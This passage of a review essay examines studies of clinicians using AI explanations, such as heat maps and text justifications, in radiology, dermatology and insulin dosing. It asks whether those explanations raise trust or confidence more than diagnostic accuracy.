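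Because Jabbour and colleagues' main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, the result shows a failure to detect errors but doesn't establish that heat maps raised trust, so it doesn't demonstrate a trust–accuracy gap. At face value, the heat maps helped a little with both kinds of model. The experiment is evidence against relying on them as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that they made anyone worse at catching errors.

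The result surprised the researchers, who had considered the maps obviously wrong. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, the graduate students who spotted the wolf classifier's reliance on snow had training in machine learning and saw the same flaw across several photographs. But 66.7% of Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who don't know that a model can use age as a shortcut have little reason to suspect it when a map highlights a collarbone.

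*The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a later survey of 941 academic physicians, found that 62% were concerned that AI could replicate human biases. Awareness may have grown, but the two figures come from different groups and different questions, and a physician who worries about bias in general may not be able to recognise it on an X-ray.

Clinicians may also have noticed the odd patches and dismissed them. Heat maps are imprecise even when the model is sound. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven heat-map methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, in which the maps located the abnormalities less well than human experts did. A clinician used to imprecise maps might blame the map and still accept the diagnosis. Others may hardly have looked at the map, in which case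 the problem was a lack of checking, not a mistaken belief. The accuracy figures don't show which of these happened.

### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

Jabbour and colleagues paired bad predictions with heat maps that revealed the problem. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, left the AI's advice unchanged and corrupted only the explanation. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and can list the ten items that most influenced each dose, such as a blood glucose reading or yesterday's injection.

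Eight clinicians in China took part, four with one to three years of experience and four with more. In the main study, they set doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart: once unaided, once with the AI's dose, and once with both the AI's dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

| | Average error in dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
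| Unaided | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the dose alone. Among the senior clinicians, it improved accuracy only modestly but raised confidence significantly. This resembles the form of the gap in which accuracy stays flat, although the study measured clinicians' confidence in their own decisions, not their trust in the AI. Confidence may also have risen because the clinicians saw the same patients again, with the conditions always in the same order.

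In a further test on ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each item was shown with the wrong influence. Experts checked that no shuffled item made medical sense by chance. The clinicians still received the AI's ordinary dose recommendation and were not told that the explanations were faulty. The benefit of explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior doctors were the most likely to do worse.

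He and colleagues don't report whether any of the clinicians noticed that the reasons were nonsense, and their measure of benefit can't show this because it combines changes in dose accuracy with changes in confidence. A doctor would score worse either by recognizing the nonsense and becoming less sure or by believing it and moving to a worse dose. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the test shows at most that the content of an explanation can affect decisions when the advice stays the same.

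The unshuffled explanations could also give clinicians a wrong idea of the system. Experts reviewed early explanations for He and colleagues, who then added constraints to make later ones fit medical knowledge. One early explanation counted a drop in a patient's lunchtime insulin, combined with a rise in the glucose reading after lunch, as a reason for a lower dose. With the constraint, the same combination counted as a reason for a higher dose. The share of the experts' own top reasons that appeared in the list of ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

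But the constraints applied to the program that wrote the explanations, not to the network that set the doses. If the network had in fact set a lower insulin dose because glucose was higher, the corrected explanation would have hidden the fault. The more plausible explanations could lead clinicians to think that the system reasons more like a specialist than it does.

### Whether experience corrects the belief

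Doctors who use a system for months see how their patients fare, so outcomes might eventually correct a mistaken belief about it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who averaged more than ten years of work experience. The AI gave classifications without explanations, so the experiments tested whether physicians learn that advice is wrong, not how they interpret the reasons given for it.

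Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the drug's actual effectiveness was the same for both groups. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

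In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
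| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI had labeled highly sensitive and judged the drug more effective for them. In the first, their average rating of the drug for the other group was almost exactly right, so the false label mainly made them overrate the drug where the AI had recommended it. In the second, they also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

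The physicians' own choices may have helped hide the AI's mistake. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, but only about 12 "lowly sensitive" ones. In the second, it would be about 16 and 8. A physician who counted only these recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug in each group, but following the AI's labels left few untreated "highly sensitive" patients to compare. Consistent with this explanation, physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for that group, though a correlation can't establish the cause.

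In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who thought it more reliable were not measurably more likely to follow its labels.

The physicians' deference may have been partly reasonable. They knew nothing about the disease, nothing on the screen identified the AI as untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, but argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries physicians had seen. The task was also much simpler than medical practice, where a doctor would know the patient's history and have more than two options.

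Outcomes are probably even less useful for correcting beliefs about explanations. When the X-ray software that reacts to portable machines correctly reports pneumonia, the doctor learns that the diagnosis was right and will probably assume the explanation was too. The more accurate the software is, the more often this happens. The doctor could discover the mistake only when the shortcut leads to a wrong diagnosis, and even then would have to work out that the explanation was misleading too.

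### Repairing the belief

Cinà and colleagues reply that misunderstanding is a reason to train users rather than abandon explanations. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody considers this a good argument against significance testing. They also argue that the problem with highlighted regions mostly concerns images. Each item in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a clinician who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it makes sense.

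Clearly named items remove one source of confusion, since "glucose" can't refer to an unknown pattern of pixels. But participants in Xuan and colleagues' study also worked with clearly named items, such as the rate of on-time payments, and still drew conclusions that the explanations couldn't support. The insulin system used patient records too, and its revised explanations could have misrepresented the network even though every item was easy to understand.

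Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians might need more experience and training with explanations, and that text might work better than images, as Healthcare Dive reports. Kayser and colleagues' later chest X-ray experiment casts doubt on the second suggestion, because participants caught fewer errors with text alone than with heat maps. Lack and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

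Training also has to displace existing beliefs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding from correction. Similarly, after reading about an explanation that did rank the factors by importance, one of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees insisted on continuing to use the curves because they also showed what would happen if a factor changed.

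The best evidence that such beliefs can change comes from Xuan and colleagues' second study, which had 316 online participants. One group saw an explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation, and why. A third group's chatbot did the same, then showed a second explanation that contained the answer. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. Six of the questions couldn't be answered from the explanation, and the correct response was to say so.

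| | Score with list of factors | Score with curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot states the limits and shows a second explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from people recognising what the explanation left out. For the list of factors, the published scores imply that people correctly answered about 37% of the six unanswerable questions with the note and about 73% with the fuller chatbot. Their scores on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

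These participants were lay people judging credit decisions, and they took the test straight after asking a chatbot at least ten questions. Xuan and colleagues measured whether the participants understood the explanations, not whether they trusted the AI appropriately or caught its errors. A clinician might learn that a heat map can't show what the software recognised and still be unable to check whether the software recognised the right thing.

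Ghassemi thinks explanations are better used in auditing, to help people monitor AI systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, so the model's predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. An auditor who finds the same strange reason in hundreds of cases can investigate the model before clinicians use it, whereas a doctor who sees it once has to decide what to do about one patient. Cinà and colleagues would still involve that doctor in the audit, since a clinician who spots an odd reason can report it even without knowing whether the advice is wrong.

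## How training and the order of decisions change the effect

A dermatologist who reads in an AI explanation that a mole has an irregular border can judge whether that is true, whether it matters in a mole of this kind, and whether the explanation leaves out something more important. A person without medical training can at best judge whether the statement is true. In the checking formula, training raises the chance that a check catches an error and lowers the effort of checking. If a novice's check catches 10% of errors instead of 60%, its benefit in the earlier example falls from 1.2 units to 0.2, so the novice has little reason to check.

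*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared how lay people, medical students and physicians used AI explanations of skin photographs. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". If so, the same explanation could help an expert reject an error and lead a novice to accept it. The order of decisions should matter too, since people who answer before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare it with.

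### Lay people judging moles

In the first experiment, 623 participants without medical training had to tell melanoma from ordinary moles. They learned a standard checklist of warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and then each judged 12 photographs. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction with only a confidence score, with a heat map, with three similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a text explanation. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer, while others saw the advice from the start.

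GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the texts. It received the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, with instructions to justify it briefly and list only criteria it was certain of. The texts therefore had little room to express doubt, unlike those in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, which kept the hedges of real radiology reports.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from participants' unaided first answers.

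| Support | Right advice | Wrong advice | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanation formats that helped more when the AI's advice was right also hurt more when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) concludes that text explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong advice instead of helping people evaluate the advice.

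For lay people, text was the best format over all photographs but the worst on those the AI misread. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, they scored 4.8 points higher with text when the AI was right and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. By the threshold formula from the section on measurement, text is better overall if the AI is right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 57.5%, of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83.3% of the time, which gives text an advantage of 2.9 points and matches the difference between the two overall gains.

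But missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. At 83.3% AI accuracy, text keeps its advantage only if the errors it adds are, on average, less than about 3.7 times as harmful as those it prevents. Across all four formats, AI support raised accuracy by 11.1 points on ordinary moles and by only 0.5 points on melanomas, so it mainly prevented false alarms. If the extra benefit from text also comes mainly from preventing false alarms, a few additional missed melanomas could outweigh it.

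Results with text did not differ significantly from results with the prediction alone, either for right advice or for wrong advice. But the gap between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice was significantly wider with text (p = 0.035), which is consistent with text making people more willing to agree in general.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. People did about 11 points better with text than with heat maps when correct advice came with a poor explanation, but 12 points worse when wrong advice came with a good one. Kayser and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays, so some medical training may not prevent it.

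In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal but non-cancerous mole for a melanoma, and the text described the mole as asymmetrical. Participants had just learned that asymmetry was a warning sign, so checking the text against what they knew would have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. A dermatologist would also know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical.

Xu and colleagues write that lay people trusted text explanations most, but they infer this from participants' decisions, which measure reliance. Confidence rose by 1.9 points both with text and with the prediction alone. But when the advice was wrong, people's confidence tracked their accuracy less well with text than with the other formats.

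Participants also rated the AI on four statements, including one about trusting it. Lay people who gave it higher ratings were more likely to be wrong on both photographs that the AI misread. Physicians' ratings did not predict their answers in this way. Everyone gave the ratings at the end, so lay people may have rated the AI highly because they had already agreed with it.

Relying on this AI was a reasonable policy for a novice. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% with its support. Someone who copied every prediction would have scored 83.3%, but would have caught none of the AI's errors.

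### Primary care physicians on a harder task

The second experiment included 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without seeing the patient's history. The AI chose from 34 conditions and was right in about 79% of cases.

The physicians' unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Skin disease is hard to diagnose from a photograph alone. The Hospitalist describes an earlier experiment in which primary care physicians were right 19% of the time and dermatologists 38%, even though they could give up to four diagnoses per image.

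The table gives the changes with AI support, again in percentage points.

| Support | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis in top three | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 | +1.8 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 | +2.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | +2.4 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 | +3.5 |

Physicians' confidence rose most and their accuracy rose least when they saw text explanations. This pattern resembles a trust–accuracy gap, but with confidence in place of trust. The increase in confidence was significant with text and heat maps, but not with the prediction alone. Still, the evidence is weak, because text did not differ significantly from the prediction alone in accuracy (8.1 points lower) or confidence (1.7 points higher).

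At face value, text had the opposite effect on physicians to the one it had on lay people. With text, physicians were 10 points less accurate than with the prediction alone when the advice was right, and 2.8 points more accurate when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant. If both are real, text would be the better format only if the AI were right less than about 22% of the time. Text may have made physicians more sceptical of all the advice without helping them tell which advice to doubt.

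Scepticism made the physicians less accurate with this AI, so their main problem was under-reliance. With support, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, far below the AI's own accuracy. The right diagnosis was among their top three about 60% of the time, so they may often have listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

By contrast, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, who gained most from a step-by-step text, were working in their own specialty and had some information about each patient. Their AI also generated its reasoning as part of reaching a diagnosis, whereas GPT-4V generated a justification for a diagnosis another system had already made.

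Text did help physicians in one way, as their confidence tracked their accuracy better with text (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), even when the advice was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, an average of 19 in each, so the correlation with text comes from a small group. Even a perfect correlation would show only that confidence and accuracy rise together, so physicians could still be far too confident on every case.

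### How much the physicians had to lose

When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. In the MIT news report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe goes further and states that clinicians caught the errors.

But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall far. Lay people started at about 70%, and wrong advice lowered that by 21.1 points, or roughly three in ten of their correct answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points. A study that gave each physician two or three pieces of wrong advice could easily miss a change that small.

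The physicians can't have corrected many of the AI's errors either. If they were about as accurate on these photographs as on the others, their first diagnosis was wrong more than eight times in ten. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician follows the AI's wrong advice and replaces one wrong diagnosis with another, for example by mistaking Lyme disease for psoriasis and then accepting the AI's suggestion of eczema.

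Comparing the physicians with the 320 medical students is a fairer test of training, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential, and participants with more knowledge of skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those with less.

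This measure can't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing two out of two cases and a 69% chance of missing three out of three, so most such physicians would count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI would have only about a 9% chance of missing both cases. The physicians may have counted as deferential less often than the students because they knew more diagnoses, not because they were better at resisting bad advice.

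Resilience varied unevenly with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI states that it "scaled directly" with experience. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. Those with five to ten years, or more than 20, did not differ significantly from the least experienced group.

Habits of thought may matter as well as medical knowledge. Participants answered three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if ten printers need ten seconds to print ten pages. Physicians who scored higher were less likely to defer to the AI, perhaps because people who question their own first answer also question the AI's.

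Participants who did worse unaided were more likely to defer. Deferential lay people scored 65.8% before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others, and the difference among physicians was larger. Part of this difference follows from how deference was defined, because the unaided score includes the photographs that deferential participants later got wrong. The deferential lay people also gained more from AI support (9.3 points, against 3.8 for the others), since the AI was much more accurate than they were. The people the AI helps most may therefore be the least able to notice its errors.

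### Specialists reading X-rays and mammograms

Earlier experiments on chest X-rays compared specialists with other doctors who also read them at work. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians eight X-rays with written advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two. The advice had no annotations, so the experiment tested how expertise affects reliance on advice, not how it affects the use of explanations.

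| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Better on right advice than on wrong | 40.1% | 37.5% |
| Misled by all wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected all wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

More of the radiologists than of the other physicians resisted the wrong advice completely, but as a group they lost about as much accuracy when the advice was wrong. The researchers randomly chose which X-rays came with wrong advice, so harder X-rays can't explain the drop. But the study had no condition without advice, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm.

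The radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice one point lower than that of right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Experts can therefore also express doubts about an AI that don't show in their decisions.

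*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports the annotated X-ray experiment mentioned in the background section, which was a second experiment by the same team. With annotations, accuracy was 5.7% higher among internal and emergency physicians, a significant gain, and 3.4% higher among radiologists, which was not significant. Internal and emergency physicians also rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, and radiologists rated it 0.11 points higher.

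All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the results show how much annotations raise accuracy when the AI is right (g in the threshold formula) but not how much they lower it when the AI is wrong (l). The experiment therefore can't show how accurate an AI must be for annotations to help overall. The non-specialists may have gained more because they needed the help more or because they agreed more readily with anything marked on the film, since either would raise accuracy when the advice is correct.

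The difference between the two groups may also be smaller than it looks, since a significant gain in one and a non-significant gain in the other don't prove that the gains differ. On the hardest X-ray, annotations seemed to help radiologists substantially as well. Explanations have also helped dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations added, though only 34 improved and 20 got worse.

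Expertise can even increase the harm when a system misses something. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without an older kind of computer aid. For relatively easy cancers, most of which the computer had marked, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with the aid. For difficult cancers, the six best readers' detection rate was 14.5 percentage points lower with the aid. These six could find cancers that others missed, so relying on the computer could reduce their detection rate more.

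Expertise also varies from case to case, and trained doctors may depend on the AI almost as much as novices do on cases they rarely see. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, wrong advice did particular damage on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Skin colour may have a similar effect in dermatology. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, primary care physicians working without AI did 4.6 points worse on dark skin than on light skin, though this difference was not quite significant. With AI trained to perform similarly on both, the difference was 2.9 points. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI that was right 84% of the time narrowed the same disparity, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

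### Seeing the advice first

Doctors who have already made a diagnosis will notice when the AI's differs, but those who see the AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for signs that support it. Gaube and colleagues suggested this as one reason why physicians in their first experiment, who saw the advice together with the X-ray, so often failed to reject it. They also pointed out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case themselves, so software that shows its answer immediately reverses the normal order.

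In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the results described so far for lay people and physicians came mainly from participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, since only they gave an unaided answer to compare with the later one. The share of deferential participants was higher among those who saw the advice first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points for lay people and by 19 points for physicians with text explanations. So although physicians seemed resistant to text when they answered first, they were more likely to miss all the AI's errors when they read the text before deciding.

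The 19-point increase is uncertain. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. After adjustment for differences between the groups, it fell to 12 points and was not statistically significant. The increase among lay people was not significant either. For physicians who saw only the prediction, the adjusted difference between the two orders was almost zero. Text may have a stronger effect when it comes first, perhaps because it gives the doctor a complete argument to start from, but the groups were too small to establish this.

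Final accuracy was also about the same in both orders. It differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant. People may still have caught more of the AI's errors in one order than in the other, which overall accuracy might not show.

Participants who saw the advice first could answer again with it hidden, but this did little to improve their decisions. Lay people's accuracy changed by 0.2 points, and the physicians' change of 2.3 points was not significant. Participants may have remained anchored to the AI's answer, or they may have had no new information that would change their minds. Researchers have tested other ways to preserve independent judgement, including requiring people to answer before the software shows its own answer.

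## How often trust and accuracy diverge across clinical studies

Reviews of clinical studies suggest that explanations usually raise both trust and accuracy. But many studies measured only one of the two, or compared using an AI that gives explanations to using no AI. In the few larger studies that measured both, trust sometimes, but not usually, rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In one study, trust fell while accuracy rose.

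### Counting results in medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most often heat maps. For each outcome, the review counted how many of the studies that directly measured that outcome found a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Positive effect |
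|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, such as the response to wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The 73% of studies in which trust rose and the 68% in which decisions improved come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them does not mean that explanations raise trust without improving decisions in only about one study in 20. Only 24 studies measured both outcomes directly, while nine measured only trust and ten measured only decisions. Even if the two percentages were equal, trust could have risen in one set of studies and decisions improved in another.

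Ud Din and colleagues don't report how the trust and decision results matched up within each of the 24 studies, but their figures give a rough upper limit on how often the two diverged in this way. Eleven of the 34 studies of decisions found no clear improvement, and at least four of those 11 did not measure trust directly. Trust could therefore have risen without a clear improvement in decisions in at most seven of the 24 studies.

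That limit depends on a generous definition of improvement. The review accepted comparisons with either an AI that gave no explanation or no AI at all. Comparisons with no AI count any improvement from the AI's advice as an effect of the explanation.

In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The review counts this as a positive result for explanations, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction, and the further 0.8-point gain with the heat map was not statistically significant.

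The heat maps probably changed few decisions. When neurosurgeons did change an answer after seeing them, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. If each neurosurgeon read all 25 scans and chose between two tumour grades, a net gain of 0.8 points would mean that about 18 of 875 answers changed, with roughly 13 corrections and five or six new mistakes.

Few studies in the review tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Both positive safety results came from systems designed to counter over-reliance. Of the other four studies, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. This high rate doesn't establish that the explanations caused them to follow it.

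Ud Din and colleagues excluded the largest relevant experiment they found from their counts because Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who ran it, had made the explanations by hand. The experiment collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

Most of the evidence in the review is also weak. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and only eight had a low risk of bias. By the review's descriptions, only two of those eight compared diagnoses with AI advice alone to diagnoses with AI advice and an explanation. One was the neurosurgeon study, and the other was Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment on breast images, in which accuracy fell. The better studies therefore give less reason for optimism than the overall count does.

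Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for example-based explanations than for heat maps. However, the strongest study supporting this had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it compared types of explanation with one another. The two studies in which similar or contrasting cases helped clinicians avoid over-reliance had only 10 and 16 participants. In Xu and colleagues' larger experiment, when the advice was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell slightly more with similar images than with heat maps.

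### Larger studies that measured both

Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, and their results are less favourable to explanations. Of the 13 studies they reviewed that tested the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Ten studies tested the effect on trust or related attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three.

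Five studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured performance, attitudes and actions together. Four of them tested explanations, and each of the four had a different combination of results. Three more studies tested explanations and measured performance and attitudes, but not actions. The table compares the performance and attitude results for all seven, using the review's classification.

| Study | Clinicians | Trust or related attitudes | Accuracy |
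|---|---|---|---|
| Optometrists with ambiguous AI output | 30 | Rose | Fell |
| Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours | 35 | Rose | No change |
| Physicians reading annotated X-rays | 223 | Rose | Rose |
| Remote screening for strep throat | 121 | Fell | Rose |
| Boxes or typical images on X-rays | 220 | No change | Rose |
| Decisions in neurology | 365 | No change | No change |
| Choice of antidepressant | 220 | No change | No change |

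Only the two smallest of the seven studies show a trust–accuracy gap. Seven studies on different tasks can't reliably show how often the gap occurs, but they count against the idea that explanations generally raise trust more than accuracy. In the strep throat study, a developer who judged the explanations by trust would have rejected the ones that helped.

Some of these labels are also debatable. The "rise" in accuracy with boxes is measured against typical images, not advice alone. All the advice in the study of annotated X-rays was correct, so the study could not detect a loss of accuracy on wrong advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues classify that study as finding no effect on trust. The labels probably differ because the physicians rated annotated advice slightly higher but were no more confident in their own diagnoses, and reviewers can treat either measure as trust.

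Counting overall accuracy also hides losses that occur only when the AI is wrong. For instance, Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment would count as "no change". In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. Attitudes did not change in two of these, the studies of boxes and of antidepressants, so clinicians can become worse at catching errors without reporting more trust.

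### When explanations lower trust

In Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, explanations raised trust in five of ten studies, had no effect in three, and raised or lowered it in two, depending on the explanation. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. Some of the five positive results came from asking clinicians what they thought of explanations, not from comparing their trust with and without them. In one survey, for example, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust and use an AI if they found its results explainable.

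Naiseh and colleagues ran both studies. In the first, they interviewed physicians and pharmacists who used an AI tool for cancer prescriptions. Some skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant, too complex or likely to delay a decision. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm a judgement they had already made. In the second, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

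A fall in trust can be the right response. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations that accompanied incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. Averaging over all cases would hide this fall if trust also rose on correct advice, and a study that treated higher trust as the goal would count the fall as a failure.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, looked at a wider set of 140 studies, not all of which involved explanations. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used people's own ratings, 17 observed behaviour, and only six measured calibration, for example by checking whether people trusted the AI when it was right. They conclude that the evidence can't establish the size or even the direction of any gap between stated trust and observed reliance.

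### Two experiments on melanoma

A German-led research team tested similar explanations twice and got different results for accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as thick branching lines, and outlined them on the image.

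The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they made the same kind of diagnosis, first with plain AI advice and then with explanations.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 clinicians | 76 dermatologists |
| Images per person | About 15 | 16 |
| Accuracy with AI advice alone | 72.3% | 79.9% |
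| Accuracy with explanation added | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Significant gain from the explanation? | No (p = 0.34) | Yes (p = 0.013) |
| Trust | Rose | Not measured |

In a 2024 study, trust and confidence rose significantly but accuracy did not. The published increases were 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, but the average ratings rose by only about 3.5% each, from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale for trust and from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence. The published figures seem to average the percentage change for each image, which gives more weight to rises than to falls. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average rating is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%.

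The clinicians' trust also didn't track the AI's confidence. The explanation let them see how confident the AI was, yet they rated their trust at 6.95 when its confidence was high and 6.96 when its confidence was low. Trust depended much more on agreement, averaging 7.55 when the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they differed. A rise in trust ratings may therefore partly reflect a rise in agreement, which increased from 77.1% to 79.5% once the clinicians saw explanations.

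The team offers several reasons why the dermatologists' accuracy improved in 2025. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without also rating their trust and confidence. The AI was more accurate, and it showed only the feature it was most sure of, whereas the earlier version listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. If the shorter explanation caused the improvement, developers could improve accuracy by showing fewer features.

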